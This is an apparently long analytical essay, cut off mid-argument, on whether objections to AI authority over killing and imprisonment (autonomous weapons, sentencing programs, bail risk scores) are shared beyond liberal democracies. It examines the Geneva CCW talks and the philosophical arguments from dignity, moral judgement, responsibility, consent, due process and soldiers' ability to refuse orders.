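# Is opposition to AI making life-and-death decisions shared across political cultures?

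## What is objected to, and what it would mean for the objection to be shared

Opposition to AI making life-and-death decisions is the view that no AI system should have the authority to kill people or take away their liberty. Its best-known target is the "killer robot", a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own, but it also applies to policing, criminal courts and the command of nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has for years urged governments to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a November 2026 Associated Press report.

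The demand that AI never make life-and-death decisions allows no exceptions for particular countries. Yet many of the reasons people give for it, such as individual rights or the right to a fair trial, are central to liberal democracy, and a large part of humanity lives under other kinds of government. This raises the question of whether people elsewhere also object, and on what grounds, or whether the demand is a local conviction expressed in universal terms.

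The answer has practical weight because governments are trying to write a common rule. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. It has 128 member states, they decide by consensus, and any one of them can block a proposal. In November 2026 they agreed to go on talking for two more years, and the Turkish outlet A News noted that they left open whether the result will bind anyone. A rule made in this way has to give every government some reason to accept it. Suppose the only reasons on offer presuppose that a state answers to individuals who hold rights against it. A government that rejects this premise then has no reason to sign, and if it signs under pressure it has little reason to comply. (The reasons need not be the same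 for everyone, which is a complication.)

### Four cases

"Decide" is an imprecise word for what software does. A system produces an output, such as a match with a target profile, a number of months, or a score. The moral issue is how that output comes to affect the person it concerns. Under AI authority, the output determines what is done to the person, with no further human decision. Under decision support, a human decides, using the output as advice. Under nominal human approval, a human formally decides but in practice accepts whatever the system produces.

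One example of AI authority over a life is a drone that soldiers launch over a stretch of front line with instructions to attack anyone who matches a profile, such as a person carrying a rifle. Twenty minutes later, the drone selects a man and kills him without any human having looked at him.

Suppose a court convicts someone, and a program calculates the prison sentence from the offence and the criminal record. If the sentence takes effect without review, this is AI authority over liberty. A right of appeal would make the case less clear, because a human judge could then reconsider the sentence, but only for prisoners who ask, and perhaps after they have spent months in a cell.

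A risk score is harder to classify. A judge deciding bail receives an estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. She is free to ignore it, but she follows it in 98 cases out of 100. Formally, this is decision support. A careful judge with a good score would also agree with it most of the time, so her rate of agreement does not show that her approval is merely nominal. To determine that, one would have to know whether she forms her own view and whether she would depart from the score if the facts of the case called for it.

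The last case is an automated nuclear launch, in which a system detects an incoming attack and fires without a commander's order. Its output determines whether millions of people live or die, but it assesses none of them individually. People can reject this arrangement for reasons unrelated to who should judge whom. A general with no qualms about machines killing people may reject it for fear that a false alarm would destroy his own country. Even unanimous rejection of automated launch would therefore be weak evidence of a shared moral objection.

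Someone might deny that the drone has any authority either. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes target selection in military doctrine as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages. An autonomous weapon would normally be used near the end, to match what its sensors detect against a profile that humans defined. On one reading, the humans have already selected the target, and the machine only finds an instance of it. The same argument can be made about the sentencing program: officials wrote the rule, and the program applies it much as a judge applies a mandatory sentence.

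But choosing a category of target still leaves open which people belong to it. Someone or something has to establish that a particular man is carrying a rifle and not a length of pipe, and whoever wrote the target profile could not have done that. Sari makes a similar argument from the laws of war, which require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. He argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object, so nobody can fully meet it at the moment of launch. This is a good reason to define AI authority by who or what decides about the individual, and to ask whether any human decides about that particular person after the system produces its output.

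Some arrangements fall between the cases. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News article carried by NDTV, describes a US military targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under monitoring, a strike goes ahead unless a person stops it. If the monitor has the time and information to stop it, letting it proceed is arguably a decision. If forty strikes an hour scroll past, it is not, and the AI in effect has authority over the strikes while the human only watches. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the phrase "in the loop" alone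 does not specify how much the human does.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense used almost these words in its 2023 directive, and the ICRC's wording is close. But there is less agreement than these definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term means.

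One dispute concerns whether a weapon's purpose matters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, when the CCW's expert group settled its working description in September 2026, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have themselves identified, from a category within which the system determines what to attack. The description covers a weapon sent against such a category.

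States also argued over the word "lethal". Some regarded lethality as an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin on the talks. The chair kept the word and added that a system still fits the description even when used only to injure people or damage objects.

None of these definitions matches what people object to. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, searches for, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input. It is an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions, but a missile is not alive, so someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill a person can consistently accept the Phalanx. Not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, as A News points out, and the pilot of a remotely piloted drone may make the whole decision. Campaigners therefore ask specifically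 for a ban on systems that target people and on systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

The Geneva talks also cover only some of the relevant uses of AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) explains that late changes narrowed the expert group's final text from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution from that December, affirms that human rights law also applies to such weapons, which matters if a police force wants to use one. The sentencing program and the risk score are not weapons, so a Geneva treaty would not apply to them. Evidence of what states think about using AI to imprison people has to come from courts and criminal procedure.

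### What makes human control meaningful

Those who object usually ask for meaningful human control, which means control by a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, stress that a formal place in the loop is not enough, and add that the person must be able to monitor the system as it runs. They also cite research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, and on how people who only watch a system lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. The bail judge can intervene and will answer for the outcome, but she may not understand how the score was produced.

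Diplomats have mostly dropped the word "meaningful" when describing human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and gives the purpose as compliance with international law. The text the group adopted in September 2026 also affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for legal compliance. Governments interpret this language very differently. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the words not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that human control is important and that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria's delegate said that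 humans must always remain in control and asked for binding rules.

All three governments endorse "human control", but this does not show that they share the objection. Governments that use the same phrase can differ on the verdict (the judgement that AI must not decide), on the ground (the reason for that judgement), or on both. The draft of December 2025 asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version cut the reference. The remaining text ties human control to obeying the law, which is a conditional ground. If a machine one day complied with the laws of war better than soldiers do, a government that relied on this ground alone could drop its demand for control, while someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill would still object.

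### Regimes, cultures and liberal values

Regime type and political culture are often discussed together in this debate, but they should be distinguished. Regime type is how a state is ruled, ranging from liberal democracy to closed autocracy, which has no competitive elections. Political culture is the set of beliefs about authority, rights and duty that are common in a society, whatever its regime. Taiwan and mainland China share much of their cultural inheritance but have opposed regimes. Japan and France are both democracies, but Japan retains the death penalty, which France abolished in 1981. If people in Beijing and Paris disagree about AI judges, regime or culture could be the cause. Comparing Beijing with Taipei, or Tokyo with Paris, helps to separate the two, though imperfectly, because decades under a regime also change what people believe.

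"Liberal democratic values" needs the same treatment, because the phrase bundles four commitments:

- individual rights against the state, which limit what it may do to a person even for the benefit of the majority;
- government by consent, so that those who rule need authority from the ruled;
- due process before independent courts;
- a duty to justify coercion to those who suffer it.

A society can have some of these without the rest. Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts and an unelected governor. An elected government with a large majority can strip a minority of its rights. A religious court may have to give the accused a hearing and reasons for its ruling, even where no one thinks the ruler governs by consent.

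The claim that the objection "depends on liberal democracy" is thus several claims, and they are not equally plausible in all four cases. Due process bears directly on the sentencing program. It is much less relevant to the man with the rifle, since no court would have tried him before a human soldier shot him. He also never consented to the enemy's government. If he has a complaint against the drone that he would not have against the soldier, it must come from his rights, from the justification his killers owe him, or from outside liberal thought. And if an objection rests only on the idea that the accused must be heard, and people in many illiberal societies hold that idea, calling its ground "liberal" does not settle who can accept it.

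### What "shared" could mean

Two people might tell a pollster that no machine should be allowed to kill, but for different reasons. One is a nun who believes that only a being with a conscience may take a life, and the other is a retired colonel who has seen software mistake a tractor for a tank. The nun's objection is also stronger, since better software would change only the colonel's mind. Jungherr and colleagues draw this distinction between principled opposition and opposition that is conditional on outcomes, which a yes-or-no poll does not record.

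It also matters who holds the objection, because publics, officials and moral traditions can differ within a single country. A public may oppose a weapon that its own defence ministry is buying, and a diplomat may denounce in Geneva what he would defend at home. A religious or philosophical tradition has texts and interpreters rather than an opinion of its own, and the interpreters may disagree.

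There are three competing claims about how far people share the objection. A fourth, the strategic explanation, concerns only governments. It holds that what they say about AI authority reflects their interests rather than a moral objection. The table sets out what one would expect to find if each claim were true.

| Claim | Surveys | Court rules | Treaty votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality: people in all political cultures share the verdict, on largely the same grounds | Most people everywhere reject AI authority and give similar reasons | States of every regime type reserve judgment to humans, with similar justifications | Support comes from every regime type, in the same moral terms |
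| Dependence: the verdict stands only where people accept liberal democratic values | Rejection rises with attachment to the four commitments and fades without it | Such rules cluster in liberal democracies | Support follows regime type |
| Convergence: people share the verdict, on different grounds | Rejection is similar everywhere, but the reasons differ | Rules are similar, but their justifications differ | Support is broad, and states argue over the stated reasons more than over the rule |
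| Strategic explanation: states follow their interests | No direct prediction, since publics may object where governments do not | Governments automate where it strengthens their hold on the courts and keep human judges where it does not | Votes follow arms programmes, alliances and threats |

Universality and convergence differ only in people's reasons for objecting, so polling people only on whether they object cannot distinguish the two, however many countries are covered. The strategic explanation is compatible with any of the other three. For example, publics across the world might object for the same reasons while their governments voted according to the weapons they had.

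The word "stands" in the dependence claim is also ambiguous. It can mean that people hold the verdict only where they accept liberal values, or that the verdict is *justified* only given those values. Surveys can test only the first claim. Many people might reject AI judges for bad reasons, even if the only good reason is a liberal one.

Treaty votes are a better test of whether a state's position depends on its political culture or its strategic interests, because for some states the two predict opposite votes. A liberal democracy with a large autonomous weapons programme would vote for a ban if it followed its values and against one if it followed its interests. The predictions are reversed for an autocracy that has no such programme and fears its neighbour's.

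## Objections to the act itself: dignity, moral judgement and responsibility

Philosophers have made three arguments, based on dignity, moral judgement and responsibility, that AI authority over life or liberty is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs and whoever controls it. One way to test whether any of them depends on liberal democratic values is to imagine a provincial official who holds none of those values. He believes that the good of the community outranks any individual's claims, that rulers need nobody's consent, that courts should follow the ruler's instructions, and that the state owes a prisoner no reasons. He still has moral beliefs, since he thinks murder is wrong and despises corrupt colleagues, and he may be devout. An argument does not depend on liberal values if he could accept all its premises without contradicting himself, even if it would not persuade him.

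### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the case from dignity in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. Suppose, he wrote, that autonomous weapons obey the laws of war and save lives on average. It might still be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill, and if it is, no level of technical competence could justify them. The philosopher Peter Asaro had been blunter the year before. In a sentence that Kahn (2022) quotes, he appealed to morality, dignity, justice and law and concluded that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Neither man numbered his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

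1. A human life has a worth that anyone who takes it must acknowledge.
2. To acknowledge it, a human being has to deliberate about the killing and bear the moral cost of the decision.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it has neither morality nor a life of its own to lose.
4. Under AI authority, no human does it either.
5. AI authority to kill therefore violates human dignity.

Heyns also thought humans should make other decisions with grave consequences. He cited the reluctance of legal systems around the world to try people in their absence. This example suggests how his argument would extend to prison sentences.

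Premises 2 to 4 are not political, and the official could accept them. Premise 1 is difficult because people mean at least four different things by a person's worth, or dignity.

As an individual right, dignity is a claim that each person holds against anyone who threatens it, including the state. Heyns used this sense when he wrote about policing. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes his view that unmanned force in law enforcement "violates the right to dignity" of the people it targets. The official recognises no such right. On this reading, the argument rests on liberal values from its first premise.

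If dignity means the sacredness of life, an objection based on it doesn't depend on the victim having a right. If life belongs to God, or is holy in itself, killing thoughtlessly is an offence whoever the victim is. Human Rights Watch comes close to this idea when it objects that machines would kill without the human capacity to "understand or respect the true value of a human life", and a devout official could agree with that objection. The sacredness of life gives little support to objections to sentencing programs, though, because a prison sentence leaves the prisoner alive.

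Dignity as social standing means being treated as befits one's rank. In early modern Europe, a condemned nobleman could often expect the sword and a commoner the rope. If a program sentenced a magistrate, his family might take it as an insult, because it would imply that nobody important had time for his case. The official would understand this objection at once, and it applies to prison sentences as much as to death sentences. But dignity in this sense protects people very unequally, since a deserter or a vagrant might have no standing to offend.

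Dignity as honour depends on conduct, and the killer's conduct matters as much as the victim's. A fighter who kills without taking any risk or facing anyone may disgrace himself. Related ideas survive in contemporary military ethics. Rebera and Wood (2025) maintain that martial virtues still play a crucial role in war, citing the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that these weapons dehumanise both their users and the people they kill. The official can also accept an argument from honour, but it has little bearing on prisons. Warriors have also often reserved honour for other warriors.

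Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, finds this line of argument "almost bizarre". *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, in The Strategy Bridge, quotes him as saying that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death in war. Scharre is right that shells and burning fuel kill people hideously. Heyns can reply that his concern is how the decision to kill is made, not how the victim dies, and that a human being chose to fire the shell. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that he told the Council that taking any life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation".

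It is less clear what the deliberation has to be about. A landmine kills without anyone having thought about the person who steps on it, and Heyns took this to be one reason states banned mines. But mines are horrifying partly because they kill children and farmers. *Robots as “Evil Means”* (2016), part of a debate over whether robots are evil in themselves, points out that an army can lay mines around a base in a marked area fenced off from civilians. Nobody deliberates about an intruder there either, yet the fenced minefield seems much less objectionable.

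Cruise missiles are a harder case for the argument. A commander who fires one at a headquarters has thought about the building but may know nothing about a clerk working inside. If premise 2 requires thought about each person who dies, it rules out the missile and most artillery. If it requires only thought about the attack, an officer who deliberates carefully and then launches an autonomous drone over a trench has satisfied it. A defender might answer that the clerk's death is a side effect of a human's choice of target, whereas the drone's victim is the target and no human chose him. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it would make the clerk's death more dignified.

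In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow turned to just war theory to give the objection a firmer basis. He concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Others, including Birnbacher and Pop, doubt that dignity is worth invoking at all. Sharkey (2018) discusses their criticisms in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. Another difficulty is that both sides appeal to dignity. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, list "the upholding of human dignity in death" among the considerations that can make autonomous weapons obligatory.

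### Moral judgement and mercy

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical essay on their paper, sets out the core of it as premises 1 to 3 below. Premises 4 and 5 add what the argument needs in order to reach a conclusion about killing:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
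2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Machines therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Only an agent that can exercise moral judgement may decide to kill.
5. Machines therefore may not decide to kill.

Premise 2 draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. McDowell credited the idea to Aristotle, who defended slavery, so it is not exclusive to liberals. Premise 4 comes from just war theory, which Christian thinkers developed under emperors and kings. The official could accept both premises, and could replace "kill" with "imprison". He could also reject premise 4, perhaps because he has seen too many magistrates bend the rules for their friends and would prefer that nobody exercise judgement. This disagreement is familiar among illiberal rulers and has nothing to do with rights or consent.

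The premise about machines is the weakest. As the essay points out, a learning system infers its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2015, because most AI now works this way. Purves and his co-authors concede that they might be mistaken, but insist that if they are right, their argument applies to every future machine too.

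They also argue that a machine could not act for the right reasons, even if its decisions were as good as a human's. This argument does not depend on whether moral judgement can be reduced to rules. The usual illustration is a soldier who has no conscience but follows every rule. Many people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even though their conduct would be faultless.

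*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies to this argument by noting that real soldiers are not moral exemplars. They will probably act for the right reason but may not, whereas a machine cannot act for a wrong one. The paper concludes that the machine is morally preferable, except when compared with an idealised soldier. Two other papers reject the argument outright. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* calls it unsound, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are problematic in principle.

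One reason to keep human soldiers is that even a soldier who acts out of hatred can relent. Heyns granted that human soldiers bring depravity to war, but added that some show "grace and compassion". A machine built to meet the minimum standard cannot exceed it. Mercy means sparing a person whom the rules allow you to kill, so a robot that holds its fire because a rule requires it is not showing mercy. This is true even if engineers can build in restraint, as in the claim Heyns reported that robots "can shoot second" because they have no survival instinct to make them fire first.

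This version suits the official very well. Traditionally, a king owes a condemned man nothing, so a pardon is an act of mercy. Liberal courts are, if anything, warier of mercy, since two people guilty of the same crime have a claim to the same treatment. But reserving mercy for humans does little by itself to restrain a ruler. He could let a program pass every sentence in the country, keep the power of pardon for himself, and truthfully say that a human still decides whether to show mercy.

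Landmines and cruise missiles are less of a problem for the argument from judgement than for the argument from dignity. Neither weapon makes a decision in the relevant sense, and the person who lays the mine or fires the missile can exercise whatever judgement the case demands. But if an engineer fits the mine with a sensor that tells soldiers from children, the mine then selects its victims without any moral reasons. The argument from judgement therefore applies to the new mine and not to the old one, even though anyone whose child played nearby would prefer the new one.

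The objection can therefore be only one consideration among several. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes Purves and his co-authors as claiming that such weapons are *pro tanto* impermissible, meaning that there is always a moral reason against using them, but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin offers a reason that might outweigh this objection. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would keep a military robot within the laws of war. As Schieman explains his argument, the robot only has to follow these laws better than soldiers do, and soldiers often break them. Arkin's evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey of troops back from Iraq, which recorded permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A robot would feel no anger, fear or frustration. It could carry better sensors, and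 its designers could make it more cautious about harm to bystanders. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* also argues that robots need only perform better than the average soldier, and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or observed "staggering".

*Should we stop killer robots* imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, anyone who insists on the soldier accepts 150 more attacks on wrong targets (200 rather than 50). If letting a machine decide is an overriding wrong, as Heyns suggested it might be, the soldier should still decide, despite those extra attacks. If the objection is only *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, using the machine is probably the better choice.

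The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that a machine can achieve comparable results in a city full of civilians. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that the moral case for autonomous weapons too often rests on abstract and idealised assumptions. An obvious compromise is to let the better machine advise the soldier and leave the decision to him.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) explains why armies may not keep to this compromise, though. In some kinds of combat, especially in the air, decisions will have to be made faster than a human can make them. The enemy can also jam the communication link to a human operator. Once one country has weapons that work without that link, the others have a strong incentive to acquire them too.

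Judges do not face the pressure to decide quickly that exists in battle. A judge can take a week to decide a sentence and consult the program's advice while she thinks. Arkin's argument is therefore much stronger for some weapons than for sentencing.

The official can accept this argument without any liberal premise. Whether he regards the wrongful killing of civilians as wicked or merely as a waste of ammunition that makes enemies, he has reason to want fewer errors. Rejecting liberal values does not commit him to either side of this dispute.

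### Responsibility

Sparrow asks his readers to imagine an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no malfunction. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, the authorities would charge him with a war crime, and the question is whom they should charge instead. Sparrow's answer is nobody, and his argument runs as follows:

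1. A means of waging war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The officer who launched the machine cannot justly answer for them either, once the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a machine in war is therefore wrong.

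He compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home. He likens the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully but not responsible enough to deserve punishment for what he does.

Sparrow supports premise 1 in two ways. He first appeals to respect, arguing that to kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. This comes close to the liberal duty to justify coercion to those who suffer it, which the official rejects. The idea is not exclusively liberal, however, since far older customs of blood money also give a dead man's family a claim against an identifiable killer. Sparrow's second argument is practical. If nobody can identify the culprits, nobody can prosecute war crimes, and wars become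 worse. The official can fully agree with this, since he wants to know which of his officers to punish.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on liberal values more than any other part of the argument does, although they look like plain fairness. Suppose the official's aircraft bombs prisoners whom he wanted alive. He can have the officer who launched it shot as an example to the rest, knowing that the officer could not have prevented the bombing. Sparrow would call this a grave injustice to the officer. The official might agree that the officer did not deserve to die. But he thinks that the good of the whole outranks an individual's claims, and that the officer has no right against the state that would forbid the sacrifice. He therefore thinks the state can close the gap in responsibility by decreeing who will be held responsible.

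Liberal states could try gentler remedies. Heyns's United Nations report mentions assigning responsibility in advance, recording and reviewing every lethal use, and splitting responsibility among the candidates. It does not seem unfair to blame an officer who accepts responsibility beforehand, knowing that the machine may do something terrible. Schieman grants that people will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for lethal robots they let loose. Sparrow anticipated this point, writing that we hold the commanding officer responsible when an artillery shell lands off target and kills the wrong people, but that anyone who treats an autonomous weapon as a stray shell forgets that it chooses its own targets. Existing law makes it even harder to hold the officer responsible, because a commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it, and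 he may not understand the program well enough for that. On balance, Sparrow seems right that the officer is not guilty of *this massacre*, but the officer could still be guilty of recklessness in launching the machine, which may be enough for premise 1.

Premise 4 has critics too. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to recognise human blame and respond to it appropriately. Such a response might improve the robot's conduct, but Sparrow's standard for punishment is higher, requiring suffering that other people find morally compelling. He wrote that it would not be enough to tell a grieving relative that the machine is suffering because it cannot go online to play chess.

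The argument works well for anti-personnel mines, which Sparrow thinks are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. It does not condemn the cruise missile, because the person who fires it is responsible for what it does. But Sparrow said the same of all the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, and a drone that matches men with rifles to a profile is arguably closer to those weapons than to the bomber in his story, which forms its own beliefs and learns from experience. His argument therefore applies least to simple weapons, which armies can already build, and most to systems whose behaviour their designers cannot foresee.

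### A corrupt judge and an impartial program

Suppose the only judge in a poor district sells his verdicts. The government offers to replace him with a program that applies the same published table of sentences to everyone. A defendant with no money is waiting for trial.

The argument from dignity gives a defendant no clear reason to prefer a corrupt judge to a program. The judge will deliberate about him, but mostly about how large a bribe his family can pay, so human deliberation does not guarantee that anyone acknowledges his worth. The judge is also capable of moral judgement but does not use it. In this case, the reply about soldiers' motives applies to courts too, because the program cannot take a bribe.

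Only the argument from responsibility clearly favours the judge. The state can prosecute him and tell his victims what he did. But this matters very little to the defendant if the ruler protects the judge from prosecution.

Someone who objects to AI judges will say that the right alternative to a corrupt judge is an honest one. That is a good answer when an honest judge is available. Otherwise, the objector has to tell the defendant to accept a corrupt judge or admit that the case against the program depends on who would judge instead. The official, who despises corruption, might well choose the program.

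### What survives without liberal premises

Of the three arguments, the one from moral judgement is the only one the official could accept in full without changing what it protects. He can keep the argument from dignity, but it no longer covers prison if he takes dignity to mean the sacredness of life, and it no longer covers everyone if he takes it to mean standing or honour. He can keep the argument from responsibility as a demand for someone to punish, but a scapegoat would also meet that demand.

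Even so, the argument from moral judgement depends on a claim about what machines can never do, and learning systems have made that claim harder to defend. The argument could also be outweighed if AI made sufficiently fewer errors than people, so it supports a strong presumption against AI authority but not the campaigners' "never".

The argument has a further drawback, which a liberal will notice more than the official does. Because it doesn't appeal to individual rights, a ruler has a duty to appoint people of good judgement, but a prisoner has no claim to have one of them hear his case. If the ruler hands the courts over to a program, he has governed badly, but the prisoner has no standing to object.

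## Objections about power: consent, due process and the human ability to refuse

An argument that gives the prisoner standing to object has to start from what his rulers owe him or what restrains them, and three political arguments do this. The argument from consent is that a state may coerce people only if they have authorised it to. The argument from due process is that a state owes anyone it punishes a hearing and reasons. The argument from refusal is that soldiers, police and jailers can disobey a cruel order, whereas the machines that replace them might not. Consent and due process are openly liberal ideas, but refusal is not obviously one, so it matters most to whether people under other kinds of government could share the objection.

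### Consent

The argument from consent has four steps:

1. A state may coerce people only if they have authorised it to, usually through representatives whom they can remove.
2. What they authorise is rule by office-holders, on terms the public can understand.
3. An AI system holds no office, and often nobody can state the terms on which it reaches its output.
4. AI authority to kill or imprison is therefore illegitimate.

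The provincial official rejects premise 1, but even a committed liberal should find that the argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because people can consent to a machine's decisions. Suppose a parliament debates the sentencing program for a year and adopts it, and the governing party then wins an election on the issue. Voters can authorise what they do not understand, as most already do with the rules of evidence. The more serious objection to such consent is that voters must be able to change their minds, and a country whose courts have run on software for twenty years may have no trained judges left. That is a good reason to keep some judges in work, but it does not show that a program may never pass sentence.

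The argument has a different problem in an autocracy. Nobody authorised the ruler, so by premise 1 every sentence his courts pass is already illegitimate. Replacing his judges with a program adds no further wrong, so the prisoner's complaint is about the ruler whether a judge or a program sentences him.

A weaker premise would require only that a ruler consult his subjects, an idea much older and more widespread than liberalism. Risse (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, draws on the social scientist David Stasavage, who found what he calls early democracy around the globe, not just in Greece. In these societies a ruler governed with a council or assembly whose members did not depend on his favour. Some councils involved much of the population and others only the elite, and the ruler might well have inherited his position.

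These rulers consulted people largely because they had to. They could not tax a harvest without knowing its size, and the farmers who knew could conceal it or move away. As Risse reports, Stasavage argues that new technology often undermined early democracy by removing this dependence, since a ruler who can assess the value of land himself doesn't need to ask its owner. AI could have the same effect on a far larger scale. The moral duty to consult would survive this change, but it requires only that the ruler ask. If the elders of a district agree to the sentencing program because they are sick of their magistrate, the ruler has met that duty.

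### Due process

The argument from due process gives the prisoner more:

1. Before a state punishes someone it must hear him, and afterwards it must give him reasons that he can contest.
2. Hearing someone means being open to changing the decision because of what he says.
3. An AI system cannot do this, and any reasons it prints may not be the ones that produced its output.
4. Under AI authority, no human does it either.
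5. AI authority to punish therefore denies due process.

International law contains a version of premise 1. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids states to take life arbitrarily. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that the UN committee that interprets the covenant counts a lack of due process among the things that make a killing arbitrary. Iran and Belarus are parties to the covenant, so illiberal governments can formally accept the principle, even if they do little to uphold it.

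The argument applies to police work as well as courtrooms. Police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, so they must first try to defuse a confrontation. A man with a knife who shouts that he is ill and wants to put it down has only a few seconds to plead his case. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could not communicate with him well enough to end the confrontation. He also might not know how to behave in front of a machine, which could mistake his fear for a threat.

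Premise 3 has become harder to defend. A risk score computed from a dozen answers on a form cannot reflect a plea that the form does not ask about. But a language model can process a defendant's statement that he stole the car to get his daughter to hospital, and its output may change as a result. It will also write out reasons. Nobody can be sure that those reasons produced the result, but a human judge may also decide quickly and find reasons afterwards.

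A liberal can answer that the prisoner needs somebody who *owes* him a hearing. A judge has that duty and can fail in it, while a program has no duties, however well it processes what he says. This seems the better version of the argument and also the most liberal, because it rests entirely on the duty to justify coercion to the people subjected to it.

The official could accept some weaker duties instead, such as the duty to hear petitions. Rulers with no notion of rights against themselves have taken this duty seriously. The Mughal emperor Jahangir wrote that his first order on taking the throne was to hang a chain of bells at his fort in Agra, for anyone with a grievance to shake. But a petition comes after the decision, which is too late for someone a drone has already killed, and a ruler could hear every petition while still letting a program do all the sentencing in the country.

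A duty to keep good order can support either human judges or a program, depending on the cause of unrest. Good order requires human judges if people riot because a program has jailed their neighbours, but it may require the program if they riot because the judges take bribes.

The idea of lawful command looks more promising. Many officers who care nothing for elections believe that force is legitimate only if the order comes from the ruler through a chain of command. A weapon that finds its own targets seems to break that chain, but the ruler can repair it by signing an order to deploy the weapon. Whatever the weapon does within the terms of that order then carries his authority. The objection is reduced to a rule that machines must not exceed their orders, which would protect protesters from a malfunctioning drone but not from one that worked as the ruler intended.

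### An order to fire on a crowd

The argument from refusal concerns what rulers can get away with:

1. A ruler who wants to use violence on a large scale needs many people to carry it out.
2. Those people can refuse, and some orders are so bad that many of them would.
3. Rulers know this, so they avoid such orders or give milder ones.
4. An automated force carries out any order that its controls permit.
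5. A ruler with an automated force therefore has less reason to avoid the worst orders.
6. The people he rules need that restraint, so nobody should automate the force that he can turn on them.

Suppose thirty thousand people fill the main square of a provincial capital to demand that the governor resign. He orders a battalion of four hundred soldiers to clear the square with live ammunition. The colonel has to pass on the order, and he may stall by asking for it in writing or claiming that the trucks have no fuel. Some of the soldiers grew up nearby and have cousins in the crowd. Perhaps fifty of them would shoot to kill, many more would aim high, and a few would change sides. The governor can't know the numbers in advance. If he guesses wrong, he will face a mutiny as well as a protest, so he has a strong reason to negotiate.

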